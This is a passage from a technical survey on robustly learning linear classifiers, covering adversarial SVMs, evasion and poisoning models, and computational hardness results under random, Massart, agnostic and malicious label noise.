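max(0, 1 − y(w·x − θ) + δ‖w‖\*).

All norms are convex, so the extra term keeps the training problem convex.

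The dual norm ‖w‖\* depends on how one measures movement. If δ limits the Euclidean distance, ‖w‖\* is the ordinary length of w. If δ limits the change in each coordinate (the *max norm*), the adversary can shift every coordinate by δ in the harmful direction, and ‖w‖\* is the sum of the absolute weights. For w = (3, 4), δ = 0.1 and a point with a score of 1.2, a Euclidean adversary lowers the score by 0.5, giving a loss of 0.3. A max-norm adversary lowers it by 0.7, giving a loss of 0.5.

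### Ordinary SVMs already resist a limited total movement

A learner that lets every point move by δ at once prepares for a coordinated shift of the whole dataset, which is often too pessimistic. Xu, Caramanis and Mannor (2008), in *Robustness and Regularization of Support Vector Machines*, gave the adversary a total budget instead: the lengths of all the movements must add up to at most c. They proved that if no hyperplane separates the observed data, then for every w and θ the largest total hinge loss the adversary can cause is exactly

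c‖w‖\* + Σ max(0, 1 − y_i(w·x_i − θ)).

With Euclidean distances, this is the soft-margin SVM objective, except that ‖w‖ is not squared. The two versions have the same solutions once one adjusts the constant that balances the two terms.

Moving a point by a distance a raises its loss by at most a‖w‖\*, so a budget of c raises the total by at most c‖w‖\*. The adversary reaches this bound by using the whole budget on one misclassified point, whose loss is already positive and so rises at the full rate. Every hyperplane misclassifies some point because the data are not separable, so the formula is exact. If the data were separable, the adversary might have to waste part of its budget, and the formula would be only an upper bound. For example, a point with a score of 3 has no loss until its score drops below 1.

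The penalty on w depends on whether the points share one movement budget or each have their own. With 1,000 points and a shared budget of c = 10, a model that treats the points independently must let each of them move by 10 to cover the same attacks. The total movement could then reach 10,000, and the penalty could be 1,000 times as large. Xu and colleagues use this to explain why ordinary regularised SVMs often do better than classifiers built to resist independent worst-case movements when the disturbance is more like noise than an attack.

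The theorem also gives a guarantee against a mild form of poisoning. Suppose an attacker has moved the training points by a total of at most c, and the learner minimises the formula above on the moved points. Its total hinge loss on the original points is then at most 2c‖w‖\* more than that of any competing classifier with weights w. The attack can add up to c‖w‖\* to the competitor's loss on the moved points, and the penalty term adds another c‖w‖\*. For 1,000 points, c = 10 and a competitor with ‖w‖\* = 2, the excess averages at most 0.04 per point.

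This theorem does not help against malicious or nasty noise. If an attacker moves one point by 1,000 units, the bound rises to 4 per example, while setting w and θ to zero gives a loss of only 1 per example. The theorem also does not cover flipped labels, because flipping a label does not move a point.

### Adversarial SVM models

Zhou, Kantarcioglu and colleagues (2012), in *Adversarial Support Vector Machine Learning*, adapted the worst-case hinge loss to problems such as spam filtering, where the adversary can alter its own messages but not legitimate ones. In their *free-range* model, each feature of a malicious example may move up to a fixed fraction of the way to the smallest or largest value that the feature can take. Their *restrained* model assumes that an attacker who changes a message too much makes it useless. A feature with value x may move only towards a target t, such as the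 average for legitimate messages, and it may cover at most a share

C_ξ(1 − C_δ|t − x|/(|x| + |t|))

of the gap, where C_ξ and C_δ are constants between 0 and 1. If both are 1 and the target is 6, a feature at 2 may go halfway, to 4, while a feature at 5 may cover about 91% of its smaller gap. If x and t have opposite signs, the feature may not move at all, so the model depends on where one puts the zero of each scale.

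For fixed weights, finding the worst movement in either model is a linear program. Zhou and colleagues replace it with its dual, which turns the maximum into a minimum and makes the training problem a single convex program. In their experiments on altered test data, classifiers trained for very strong attacks were too pessimistic when the actual attacks were mild. The restrained model was more robust overall across a wide range of attack strengths.

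The problem is no longer convex when it is posed from the attacker's side. In *Difference of Convex programming in adversarial SVM*, Astorino, Gaudioso and colleagues (2025) consider an attacker who may move some of the training points by a bounded distance and wants to rotate the hyperplane as far as possible. They minimise the SVM objective over both the weights w and the movements u, adding a penalty when w points in nearly the same or the opposite direction to the original weights. The objective then contains products w·u of two unknown vectors, which are not convex. As with discarding points, the extra variables are chosen to make the loss smaller. Astorino and colleagues write the objective as a difference of two convex functions and apply a descent method, which in general finds only a local solution.

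But a problem with a non-convex formulation isn't necessarily hard. The same paper treats an evasion problem in which the attacker changes at most k features of an input, each by as little as possible, so that a given linear classifier mislabels it. The limit on the number of features is not convex, and Astorino and colleagues use the same descent method, but sorting the features by weight solves the problem exactly. The attacker changes the k features with the largest weights, all by the same amount. To lower a score by 1.2 when w = (3, 4), it changes the second feature by 0.3 if k = 1, or both features by about 0.17 if k = 2.

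### Resisting altered inputs at test time

Most research on bounded movement concerns evasion, not poisoning. A classifier's *robust error* is the probability that it mislabels some allowed alteration of a fresh example. Whether a learner can make this error small in polynomial time depends on the shape of the set of allowed alterations, the class of rules, and whether the training labels are also noisy.

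A halfspace still classifies an input correctly after every movement of length up to δ exactly when the input's score is greater than δ‖w‖\*, which means that the input lies on the correct side of the hyperplane and more than δ away from it. Learning a robust halfspace is therefore the same as learning a halfspace with a margin.

In *Efficiently Learning Adversarially Robust Halfspaces with Noise*, Montasser, Goel and colleagues (2020) studied which alterations a learner can handle when the labels are clean and some halfspace has no robust error. The set of allowed alterations need not be convex, because a halfspace that labels every point of a set correctly also labels every point of its convex hull correctly. The learner needs a fast *separation procedure* that, given an input x and another point z, either confirms that z is in the convex hull of the allowed alterations of x or finds a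 hyperplane that separates z from that hull.

The learner uses the *ellipsoid method*, which finds a point in a convex set by repeatedly cutting away regions that cannot contain one. For each candidate w, it searches every training example for an allowed alteration that w mislabels. If it finds one, it can discard at least half of the remaining region, because every acceptable weight vector must classify that altered point correctly. If it finds none for any example, w is robust on the whole training set. The method runs in polynomial time if the separation procedure does. It works for limits on Euclidean distance or on the change to each pixel, and for image rotations if they have a fast separation procedure.

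Montasser and colleagues also proved a partial converse, that any fast method for computing the robust loss of halfspaces yields a fast approximate separation procedure. This does not quite show that learning requires such a procedure, since a learner might output a robust halfspace without being able to check that it is robust.

### From linear to quadratic rules

A *degree-2 threshold function* labels a point by the sign of a quadratic polynomial. Without an adversary, these functions are no harder to learn than halfspaces, because they are halfspaces in a larger space with one coordinate for each product x_i x_j. In that space, however, the set of allowed alterations has a complicated shape. Finding the worst alteration when each coordinate may move by up to δ requires maximising a quadratic polynomial over a box, which is NP-hard. For example, the polynomial that sums −x_i x_j over the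 edges of a graph is largest when the signs of the coordinates split the vertices into two groups with as many edges as possible between them, and finding that split is a standard NP-hard problem.

Awasthi, Dutta and Vijayaraghavan (2019), in *On Robustness to Adversarial Examples and Polynomial Optimization*, showed that for linear rules, the worst alteration can be found in linear time and the learner loses no robustness. For quadratic rules in n dimensions, they use a convex relaxation that replaces each coordinate with a vector to either find a harmful alteration of size at most Cδ√log n, for some constant C, or prove that none of size δ exists. If some quadratic rule has zero robust error against alterations of size δ, their learner finds a quadratic rule with robust error at most ε against alterations smaller than δ by a factor of order √log n.

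A proper learner cannot avoid some loss. Awasthi and colleagues proved that no polynomial-time algorithm can always find a quadratic rule with robust error below 1/4 at size δ, even when some quadratic rule has no robust error at that size. This assumes that NP ≠ RP (roughly, that randomised algorithms cannot solve NP-hard problems efficiently). If NP-hard problems have no quasi-polynomial-time algorithms, a proper learner also cannot avoid a loss by some fixed power of log n. The 3-SAT algorithms of 2026 are far too slow to contradict this second assumption.

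These proofs need more than one polynomial that is hard to check, because the learner could choose a different one. To prove that some loss in the size of the moves a rule can withstand is unavoidable, Awasthi and colleagues construct about n² labelled points that force any quadratic rule that fits them to have nearly the same coefficients as the hard polynomial. An improper learner can avoid this constraint because it doesn't have to output a quadratic rule. If a robust rule exists, points with opposite labels differ by more than 2δ in some coordinate. The learner can then give each input the label of the nearest training point in the max norm, which is correct for every allowed alteration of the training points.

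Other tasks are hard even for improper learners. Bubeck, Lee, Price and Razenshteyn (2019), in *Adversarial Examples from Computational Constraints*, constructed a task that is robustly learnable from polynomially many examples but, under a cryptographic assumption, not in polynomial time. Suppose, for example, that inputs from one class are the output of a pseudorandom generator and inputs from the other are truly random, both encoded with an error-correcting code so that small changes can be corrected. An extra coordinate is δ for one class and −δ for the other. An ordinary learner reads the label from the extra coordinate, but the adversary can set that coordinate to zero. A learner with unlimited time can still tell the classes apart by trying every seed of the generator, while an efficient one can do no better than guess.

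Finding the worst alteration is also hard for real classifiers, not just for these artificial tasks. Awasthi and colleagues trained a small neural network on handwritten digits, using a standard method for resisting alterations. Their relaxation found harmful alterations for 244 of 800 test images on which the usual gradient-based attack had failed. Each relaxation took about 200 seconds to solve.

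### When the labels are noisy too

Montasser and colleagues gave a polynomial-time algorithm for learning robust halfspaces under random label noise. It tolerates any noise rate η below 1/2 and handles alterations of bounded size in any of the usual norms. If the best halfspace resists alterations of size δ, the learned one is only guaranteed to resist slightly smaller ones.

The algorithm modifies the hinge loss so that the effects of flipped labels cancel out on average. The ordinary hinge loss is zero for points far on the correct side, but for a point with a flipped label it grows with distance. The modified loss keeps falling slowly as a correctly labelled point gets farther away. With η = 0.1, the loss rises at a rate of about 0.9 for points on the wrong side and falls at a rate of about 0.1 for points well inside the correct side. A distant point then has a 10% chance of raising the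 loss at rate 0.9 and a 90% chance of lowering it at rate 0.1, so the two effects balance. The modified loss is still convex.

An agnostic adversary can concentrate its errors where they do most harm, and this cancellation then fails. Diakonikolas, Kane and Manurangsi (2020), in *The Complexity of Adversarially Robust Proper Learning of Halfspaces with Agnostic Noise*, therefore relaxed the goal. They scale the data so that every input has length at most 1 and write γ for the size of the alterations. The learner must find a halfspace whose robust error is at most, say, 10% above the optimum plus ε, but it has to resist alterations of only 0.9γ. For Euclidean distance, their algorithm takes time

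2^O(1/γ²) · poly(d/ε),

and for the max norm it takes

d^O(1/γ²) · poly(1/ε).

For γ = 0.1 and d = 1,000, if one ignores the constants in the exponents, the leading factors are about 10³⁰ and 10³⁰⁰.

The algorithm resembles Ding and Xu's method for discarding outliers. It uses an *online learner*, which updates its halfspace after each example and makes at most M mistakes on data that some halfspace separates with margin γ. The algorithm repeatedly picks a random example that the current halfspace gets wrong and gives it to the online learner. While the error is more than 10% above the optimum, at least one in eleven of these examples is consistent with the best halfspace. A run that picks only consistent examples must reach a good halfspace within M corrections, and 2^O(M) runs are enough to make one such run likely. M is of order 1/γ² for Euclidean distance and (log d)/γ² for the max norm,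 which is why d appears in the base of the second running time.

Diakonikolas and colleagues also proved that, for the max norm, no proper learner with nearly this guarantee runs in time f(1/γ)·d^o(1/γ²)·poly(1/ε), for any function f. They reduce from *Label Cover*, the problem of assigning labels to k vertices to satisfy constraints between them. The halfspace's weights represent the assignment, and each of the crucial examples adds up weights with random signs. If the assignment satisfies the constraints, the weights combine in groups before the signs are applied, which makes the sums larger. For example, with k = 100 and groups of four, the sum has 25 terms of 0.04 and is typically about 0.2 in size. If the constraints fail, it has 100 terms of 0.01 and is typically about 0.1 in size. The margin γ is therefore of order 1/√k, so an exponent of k for Label Cover becomes an exponent of order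 1/γ² for the learner.

This lower bound assumed Gap-ETH, which is now known to be false. The bound still holds under the direct assumption that the gap version of Label Cover has no f(k)·n^o(k) algorithm. But the paper's conclusion that the max norm is provably harder than Euclidean distance no longer follows from a standard assumption. Diakonikolas and colleagues had left open whether plain ETH would be enough, but a proof from plain ETH would not have saved the result.

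A weaker limit holds for both norms. Unless P = NP, no proper learner with this guarantee can run in time polynomial in d, 1/γ and 1/ε. This follows from Feldman and colleagues' theorem by the same argument as for SVMs with outliers. It remains open whether the exponent of d has to grow as γ shrinks. The limit also doesn't apply to improper learners. *Nearly Tight Bounds for Robust Proper Learning of Halfspaces with a Margin* (2019), an earlier paper by the same three researchers, called the exact complexity of improper learning a challenging open problem even for Euclidean margins.

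## Can a linear classifier be learned against an adversary if nothing is known about the data?

Several of the algorithms described so far slow down as the margin shrinks, and real data may have no useful margin. With clean labels this doesn't matter, because linear programming finds a consistent halfspace in polynomial time wherever the points lie. With noisy labels, how well a distribution-free learner can do depends on how the adversary picks the errors. The learner can overcome random classification noise completely. Under Massart noise it can reach an error of about η, but probably not much less, and under agnostic noise it probably can't do noticeably better than guessing.

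### Random classification noise

Linear programming fails once a few labels are wrong, because usually no halfspace fits all the examples. The *perceptron*, an algorithm from the 1950s, is easier to adapt. Whenever its weight vector w mislabels a point x with label y, it adds yx to w, which turns the hyperplane towards classifying x correctly. (An extra coordinate that always equals 1 takes care of the threshold.)

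Flipped labels push w the wrong way. But if every label flips with the same probability η, the learner can correct for their average effect. Ideally, it would add up c\*(x)x over the points that w misclassifies, where c\*(x) is the true label. If s(x) is the label that w assigns, the average contribution of these points is

½(E[c\*(x)x] − E[s(x)x]),

because (c\*(x) − s(x))/2 equals c\*(x) where the two labels differ and 0 where they agree. The learner sees only the noisy label y, but E[yx] = (1 − 2η)E[c\*(x)x]. At 10% noise, it can therefore average yx over the data and divide by 0.8. Tom Bylander's *Learning Linear Threshold Functions in the Presence of Classification Noise* (1994) uses a correction of this kind. The running time is polynomial in 1/γ, where γ is the smallest distance from any example to the target hyperplane, and γ can be exponentially small in the dimension.

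In 1996 Blum, Frieze, Kannan and Vempala removed this dependence in *A polynomial-time algorithm for learning noisy linear threshold functions*. Their algorithm first removes outliers, meaning points that lie much farther out in some direction than the average point, not points planted by an adversary. A point x is a β-outlier if (w·x)² is at least β times its average for some direction w. If the coordinates are b-bit integers, the learner can find a region that contains at least half of the distribution and has no β-outliers for β of order db, up to logarithmic factors. It then rescales the space so that the average of (w·x)² is the same in every direction. Since (w·x)² never exceeds β times its average, it must be at least half its average for at least 1 in 2β points. Every hyperplane through the origin, including the unknown target, therefore has at least that share of the points at a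 reasonable distance from it.

This is enough for a corrected perceptron to find a hyperplane that accurately classifies the points far from it. The learner accepts those labels, sets the points aside and repeats the procedure on the rest. This produces a *decision list* of halfspaces, which labels each new point using the first hyperplane it is far enough from. The list's error on clean labels can be made arbitrarily small. In 1997 Edith Cohen gave an efficient algorithm that outputs a single halfspace.

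### Finding a halfspace that beats guessing

Agnostic noise has no such average effect to correct for. In 2006, two groups independently proved that, for any constants ε, δ > 0, it is NP-hard to find a halfspace that agrees with a fraction 1/2 + δ of the examples, even when some halfspace agrees with a fraction 1 − ε. *New Results for Learning Noisy Parities and Halfspaces* (Feldman, Gopalan and colleagues, 2006) proves this for points with real coordinates, and Guruswami and Raghavendra proved it for yes-or-no coordinates. Earlier proofs had ruled out only guarantees above 84/85 of the best possible agreement. The 2010 theorem on conjunctions, which gave the hardness results for wide-margin SVMs, strengthened both results.

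Feldman, Gopalan and colleagues start with linear equations. By repeatedly combining equations, they widen a small gap until it is NP-hard to distinguish systems in which some w satisfies, say, 99% of the equations from systems in which every w misses at least 99% of them by a clear distance. They then replace each equation a·w = b with two inequalities,

a·w > b − τ and a·w < b + τ,

for a small τ. Every w satisfies at least one of the two, and it satisfies both only if it nearly solves the equation. Each inequality corresponds to a labelled example, so the best halfspace agrees with at least 99.5% of the examples in one case and at most 50.5% in the other. If NP-hard problems have no quasi-polynomial-time algorithms, ε and δ can even shrink with the input size n, down to about 2^(−√log n).

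Letting the learner fit a quadratic boundary doesn't remove the hardness. In *Hardness Results for Agnostically Learning Low-Degree Polynomial Threshold Functions*, Diakonikolas, O'Donnell and colleagues (2010) proved that even when some halfspace agrees with a fraction 1 − ε of the examples, it is NP-hard to find a degree-2 threshold function that agrees with a fraction 1/2 + ε. Their theorem on polynomial threshold functions of any fixed degree, in the same paper, assumes the Unique Games Conjecture.

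The reduction is easiest to understand for halfspaces. Each variable of a unique game gets a block of k coordinates, one for each value the variable can take. For a constraint requiring variables u and v to have equal values, the reduction fills v's block with random numbers and copies them into u's block. It then adds a large random disturbance to each copied coordinate independently with probability ε. Finally, it shifts all of u's block very slightly up for a positive example or down for a negative one.

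A halfspace that compares one coordinate of u with the matching coordinate of v recovers the label unless that copy is disturbed, so with ε = 1% it is right at least 99% of the time. If a halfspace spreads its weight over 500 coordinates, at least one of them is disturbed in 99.3% of examples, and the disturbance hides the tiny shift. Only halfspaces that concentrate their weight on a few matching coordinates do better than guessing, and these coordinates reveal values that satisfy many of the constraints. For polynomials of degree d, the reduction copies the d-th powers of v's numbers instead, because otherwise a polynomial could pass the test using products of u's and v's coordinates.

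### Hardness for every learner

These theorems don't apply to a learner that may output any rule, but Feldman, Gopalan and colleagues noted in 2006 that such a learner would be a breakthrough. For any distribution, a constant-depth logical circuit agrees on most inputs with the sign of some low-degree polynomial, which is a halfspace in a larger space. An agnostic learner that beat guessing would therefore give a quasi-polynomial-time learner for these circuits. The fastest algorithm then known, even for an OR of ANDs, took time exponential in roughly n^(1/3).

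Early lower bounds for improper learners ruled out matching the error of the best halfspace exactly, but they did not rule out coming within a factor of 1.001 of it. Daniely (2015), in *Complexity Theoretic Limitations on Learning Halfspaces*, proved a much stronger bound based on the difficulty of random *K-XOR* formulas. Each constraint in such a formula takes K of n variables, some of them negated, and requires an even number of the resulting values to be false. The task is to distinguish a random formula from one in which some assignment satisfies nearly all the constraints.

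Roughly, we turn each constraint in a formula into a training example by negating a random selection of its K terms. The label is +1 if the number of negations is even and −1 if it is odd. The point x has a 1 for each variable that appears unnegated, a −1 for each that appears negated, and 0s elsewhere. If the formula was random, the labels are random and unrelated to the points, so no rule can predict them.

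If an assignment ψ of 1s and −1s satisfies a constraint, the label depends only on whether an even or odd number of terms is false after the random negations. The product ψ·x is the number of true terms minus the number of false ones, so the label alternates each time ψ·x changes by 2. For K = 100, the random negations keep ψ·x between −30 and 30 more than 99% of the time. A degree-30 polynomial in ψ·x can change sign between each pair of neighbouring values in that range, and it is a linear function of the products of up to 30 coordinates of x. A halfspace in about n^30 dimensions therefore predicts nearly all the labels. A learner that beats guessing whenever such a halfspace exists could be used to tell whether the formula was random.

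The best algorithms that Daniely cites for this task need about n^(K/2) constraints, which is n^50 for K = 100. The required degree grows only in proportion to √K, so for large K any fixed power of the halfspace's dimension is far below n^(K/2). Daniely assumes that, for some constants c and η, no efficient algorithm can distinguish the two kinds of formula using n^(c√K log K) constraints. Under this assumption, no efficient learner can guarantee an error below 1/2 − 1/n^a for any constant a > 0, even when the best halfspace has an arbitrarily small constant error. Under a stronger assumption, the same holds even when the best halfspace's error is as small as 2^(−(log n)^(1−ν)), for any ν > 0. For statistical query algorithms, this stronger result needs no assumption.

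Stefan Tiegel obtained nearly the same bound in *Hardness of Agnostically Learning Halfspaces from Worst-Case Lattice Problems* without assuming anything about random formulas. The proof uses continuous LWE, in which each Gaussian point x comes with a number

z = γ(w·x) + e (mod 1),

where w is a secret direction, e is a small error and γ is now a scaling factor, not a margin. Tiegel labels points with z near 0 as positive and points with z near 1/2 as negative. The positive points then lie in thin parallel slabs perpendicular to w, spaced 1/γ apart, and the negative points lie in slabs halfway between them. Anyone who knows w can read off the labels. Without w, each class looks like an ordinary Gaussian cloud to any efficient algorithm, so the labels look like coin tosses.

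A polynomial in w·x that changes sign between neighbouring slabs classifies all but the outermost points correctly. In n = 100 dimensions, γ = 2√n = 20, so about 240 slabs lie within three standard deviations of the centre. The polynomial has degree about 240, and writing it as a halfspace takes about 10⁸⁸ coordinates.

The lower bound on running time is modest because the dimension M of the halfspace is much larger than n. The proof sets n to about (log M)^(1+c) for a small constant c, so even if the lattice problem takes 2^n steps, it shows only that the learner needs about M^((log M)^c). The argument therefore requires lattice problems to be hard for algorithms that run in time 2^(n^δ) for some δ close to 1. It does not rule out a quasi-polynomial-time agnostic learner.

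The bound is almost tight in terms of the best halfspace's error. If that error is of order (log M)/M or less, the learner can draw samples until one has no errors and then use linear programming. The problem becomes hard at an error of 2^(−(log M)^(1−c)). For M = 2^100 and c = 0.1, the two thresholds are about 2^(−93) and 2^(−63), ignoring constants. *Near-Optimal Cryptographic Hardness of Learning With Homogeneous Halfspaces Under Gaussian Marginals* (2026) shows that some hardness also remains for Gaussian points, assuming LWE is hard.

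### An algorithm for Massart noise

For three decades, nobody knew whether the cap in the Massart model makes learning easier. Robert Sloan asked in 1988 whether an efficient algorithm could learn even ORs of variables under this kind of noise, and Cohen asked the same about halfspaces in 1997. No efficient algorithm was known to guarantee an error of even 49% when the noise never exceeded 1%. *Distribution-Independent PAC Learning of Halfspaces with Massart Noise* (Diakonikolas, Gouleakis and Tzamos, 2019) gave a polynomial-time algorithm with error at most η + ε, measured against the noisy labels.

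It uses almost the same loss as Montasser and colleagues' method for random noise. Let r = |w·x| be a point's distance from the hyperplane, where w has length 1. The loss is (1 − λ)r if w disagrees with the point's label and −λr if it agrees, with λ = η + ε. If w disagrees with the label of x with probability p(x), the expected loss at x is

(p(x) − λ)r.

For the target hyperplane, p(x) is the flipping probability η(x), which is always below λ, so the expected loss is negative at every point that isn't on the hyperplane. Because the loss is convex, the learner can find a w whose average loss is negative too. But this w may still have a high error, since distant points count for more. Suppose η is just under 0.4, λ = 0.4 and w divides the data into three equal groups:

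| Distance from hyperplane | Disagreement with labels | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 20% | −0.18 |
| 0.5 | 50% | +0.05 |
| 0.1 | 90% | +0.05 |

The average loss is negative, but w disagrees with 53% of the labels. Diakonikolas, Gouleakis and Tzamos proved that every convex loss has this problem on some data with Massart noise and a wide margin. The halfspace that minimises the loss on those data does no better than guessing.

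However, w does well on the distant points, and a negative average loss guarantees that some such region exists. If w disagreed with at least a fraction λ of the labels beyond every distance T, averaging over all T would give a loss of at least zero, because a point at distance r lies in the region for every T up to r. The algorithm therefore works in rounds:

1. Minimise the loss on the points that have no prediction yet.
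2. Find the distance T beyond which w disagrees with the smallest share of labels, considering only regions that contain a minimum share of the points.
3. Use w to predict the labels in that region, and remove the region.
4. Repeat until at most a fraction ε of the distribution is left, and output the decision list.

In the example, the first round would keep only the group at distance 0.9. The algorithm can start again on the other two groups because their labels still flip with probability at most η. An agnostic adversary could have put all its errors in those two groups, leaving a group in which most labels are wrong.

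If the margin is γ and the points have length at most 1, each region contains at least about a fraction γε of the remaining points, so the algorithm takes on the order of 1/(γε) rounds, up to logarithmic factors. Without a margin, the algorithm removes outliers before each round, as Blum and colleagues do, and runs in time polynomial in d, 1/ε and the number of bits per coordinate. Later researchers found an efficient algorithm that outputs a single halfspace, and they made the sample size independent of the number of bits.

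### How far from optimal is an error of η?

If every label flips with probability η, no rule can have an error rate below η on the noisy labels. But the noise may be much lower on most points. Suppose η = 0.4, but only 2.5% of the points have labels that flip at this rate and the other labels are always correct. The target halfspace then disagrees with 1% of the labels, while the algorithm guarantees only an error rate of at most about 40%. The learned rule might therefore misclassify about two-fifths of all points. A margin of 0.1 improves the guarantee by only about 0.01 percentage points.

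Three papers give evidence that no efficient algorithm can do much better. *Near-Optimal Statistical Query Hardness of Learning Halfspaces with Massart Noise* (Diakonikolas and Kane, 2020) proves that statistical query algorithms can't improve on η by more than a constant factor. *Optimal SQ Lower Bounds for Learning Halfspaces with Massart Noise* (Nasser and Tiegel, 2022) shows that they can't improve on it at all. *Cryptographic Hardness of Learning Halfspaces with Massart Noise* (Diakonikolas, Kane and colleagues, 2022) extends the constant-factor bound to all polynomial-time algorithms, assuming that LWE is hard. All three bounds hold even if the learner can output any rule. In the table, d is the dimension of the halfspace.

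| Source | Impossible error | Best halfspace's error may be as small as | Algorithms ruled out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diakonikolas and Kane | Below a constant times η | exp(−(log d)^c′), for any c′ < 1 − c | Up to exp((log d)^(1+c)) statistical queries with tolerance at least exp(−(log d)^(1+c)), for 0 < c < 1 |
| Nasser and Tiegel | Below η | 2^(−(log d)^c), for any c < 1 | Polynomially many statistical queries with tolerance at least 1/poly(d) |
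| Diakonikolas and colleagues | Below a constant times η, for small constant η | 2^(−(log d)^(1−ζ)), for any ζ > 0 | All polynomial-time algorithms, if LWE in n dimensions takes more than 2^(n^β) steps for every β < 1 |

The hard datasets resemble Tiegel's slabs, but with unequal numbers of positive and negative points. For η = 0.4, Nasser and Tiegel make 60% of the points positive and 40% negative. Along a secret direction, nearly all the negative points lie in slabs with no positive points, so a polynomial can separate the classes almost perfectly. But the averages, variances and higher moments of each class match those of a Gaussian so closely that a learner using statistical queries can't find the direction. It can do no better than label every point positive, which gives an error of 40%.

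The two classes must have unequal shares because the noise is capped. Far from the centre, beyond the polynomial's last sign change, the classes overlap and the target labels everything positive. The positive class is at least as dense there as the negative class, so at most 40% of the points at any location are negative, and the cap holds. If the classes were equal in size, up to half the points could be negative, which only a cap of η = 1/2 would allow. For η = 1/2, Nasser and Tiegel's theorem does rule out beating a random guess, even when nearly all the labels are noiseless.

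To prove the LWE version, Diakonikolas, Kane and colleagues selectively discard LWE samples until the remaining points form such slabs. The small errors in LWE blur the slabs' edges, so in some places a point is equally likely to be positive or negative, which violates the cap. They fix this by removing negative points from the affected intervals. The resulting bound doesn't rule out an efficient algorithm that isn't a statistical query algorithm and achieves an error of, for example, η/2. It also doesn't rule out a quasi-polynomial-time algorithm with a much lower error, for the same reason as in the agnostic case. *Testable Learning of General Halfspaces under Massart Noise* (2026) still describes distribution-free learning as intractable under both adversarial and Massart label noise.

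### Malicious noise

When the adversary can also plant points, the usual measure of a learner is the highest noise rate at which it still reaches a target error ε. The benchmark for efficient distribution-free learning is still Kearns and Li's method, which repeatedly draws small samples until one is clean. According to *Sample-Optimal PAC Learning of Halfspaces with Malicious Noise* (2021), this method tolerates a rate of order ε/d for halfspaces in d dimensions, below the general limit of ε/(1 + ε), which doesn't depend on d. For a target error of 10% in 1,000 dimensions, the efficient method tolerates about one corrupted example in 10,000, ignoring constants and logarithmic factors. With unlimited computation, the limit is about 9%.

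The lower bounds for agnostic noise imply that the tolerable noise rate must fall as the dimension d grows. In each of Tiegel's hard datasets, the best halfspace has a small error η. The examples it labels correctly can be treated as clean data, and the others as planted by a malicious adversary with noise rate η. A learner that achieved even 40% error on the clean part would do much better than guessing on the whole dataset, which contradicts the agnostic lower bound. So if the lattice problems are hard, no efficient distribution-free learner can tolerate a noise rate of 2^(−(log d)^(1−c)), for any constant c between 0 and 1, even when the target error is 40%. This rate shrinks faster than any power of 1/log d but more slowly than any power of 1/d, so the bound does not rule out a tolerance of order ε/√d, which would be a large improvement.

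Recent progress has come from assuming more about the clean data. *Efficient PAC Learning of Halfspaces with Constant Malicious Noise Rate* (2024) and *Attribute-Efficient PAC Learning of Sparse Halfspaces with Constant Malicious Noise Rate* (2025) give algorithms that tolerate a fixed noise rate however small ε is. The second, for example, requires a margin and clean points from a mixture of well-behaved distributions. *Smoothed Agnostic Learning of Halfspaces over the Hypercube* (2025) also says that learning halfspaces with malicious noise requires additional assumptions.

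## Which assumptions about the clean data make linear classifiers learnable?

The lower bounds for distribution-free learning rely on contrived data. In Tiegel's proof, for example, the points lie on a curved surface in a space with one coordinate for every product of the original coordinates. Real data may be much better behaved. Researchers have mostly studied the assumptions that the clean points come from a smooth, well-spread distribution such as a Gaussian, and that a wide margin separates the classes. Either assumption lets an efficient learner tolerate more corruption. Together they let it tolerate a fixed rate of malicious noise, even if the target error is far smaller than that rate.

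### Polynomial regression

In 2005 Kalai, Klivans, Mansour and Servedio showed how to learn halfspaces under agnostic noise when the points come from a well-behaved distribution. Their method has two steps:

1. Find the polynomial p of degree k that minimises the average of |p(x) − y| over the examples. This is a linear program.
2. Choose the threshold t between −1 and 1 that gives the fewest mistakes, and predict +1 wherever p(x) ≥ t.

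Suppose the best halfspace disagrees with a fraction opt of the labels, and some polynomial of degree k differs from that halfspace by at most ε on average. The halfspace and the label differ by 2 wherever they disagree, so this polynomial's average distance from the labels is at most 2·opt + ε. The polynomial p is at least as close. A random threshold misclassifies x with probability at most |p(x) − y|/2, so the best threshold has error at most opt + ε/2.

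A halfspace jumps from −1 to 1 at its hyperplane, so no polynomial can match it exactly. But the polynomial only has to be accurate on average, and few Gaussian points lie close to any one hyperplane, so a degree of order 1/ε² is enough in any dimension d. *Weighted Polynomial Approximations* (2014) notes that a degree depending only on ε also works for uniform points on the cube {−1, 1}^d or the sphere, and for every *log-concave* distribution, meaning one with density e^(−ψ(x)) for a convex function ψ. Gaussian, exponential and logistic distributions are all log-concave. If the points could come from any distribution, the polynomial would have to be accurate everywhere, which a low-degree polynomial usually can't be.

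The running time for Gaussian points is d^O(1/ε²), which is polynomial in d only for a fixed ε. For d = 1,000 and ε = 0.1, a polynomial of degree 1/ε² = 100 has about 10¹⁴⁴ coefficients. In 2021 Diakonikolas, Kane, Pittas and Zarifis proved that statistical query algorithms cannot improve the exponent by more than a constant factor.

A similar bound for the cube follows from work on an easier version of the task. In *Smoothed Agnostic Learning of Halfspaces over the Hypercube*, the learner competes with the lowest error that a halfspace can achieve after each bit of the input has flipped with probability σ. *A Near-optimal SQ Lower Bound for Smoothed Agnostic Learning of Boolean Halfspaces* (2026) shows that polynomial regression then takes time d^O(log(1/ε)/σ), and that statistical query algorithms need at least

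d^Ω(log(1 + σ/ε²)/σ).

For ε = 0.01 and σ = 0.1, the upper bound has an exponent of about 46, ignoring constants, instead of 10,000. With σ = ε², the lower bound becomes d^Ω(1/ε²). Flipping a fixed set of input bits turns one halfspace into another, so random flips cannot reduce the lowest achievable error. Any ordinary agnostic learner therefore also meets the easier target with random flips, and the lower bound applies to ordinary agnostic learning too.

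### Choosing which points to label

These lower bounds assume that the learner receives random examples. With *membership queries*, it can instead pick any point and ask for its label, although the adversary may have corrupted the answer. For Gaussian points, *Agnostically Learning Multi-index Models with Queries* (2023) reduced the running time to poly(d)·2^poly(1/ε). By querying neighbouring points, the learner can find the directions in which the labels tend to change. Only a few directions matter, so it can search them exhaustively.

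*Efficient Proper Agnostic Learning of Halfspaces* (Neeman, 2026) gives a similar result for points drawn uniformly from the cube. Its algorithm is proper, meaning that it outputs a halfspace, and the error of that halfspace is within ε of the best possible for any halfspace. The running time is poly(d) + 2^poly(1/ε), so the exponent of d no longer depends on ε. The best previous running time on the cube was d^poly(1/ε), even with queries.

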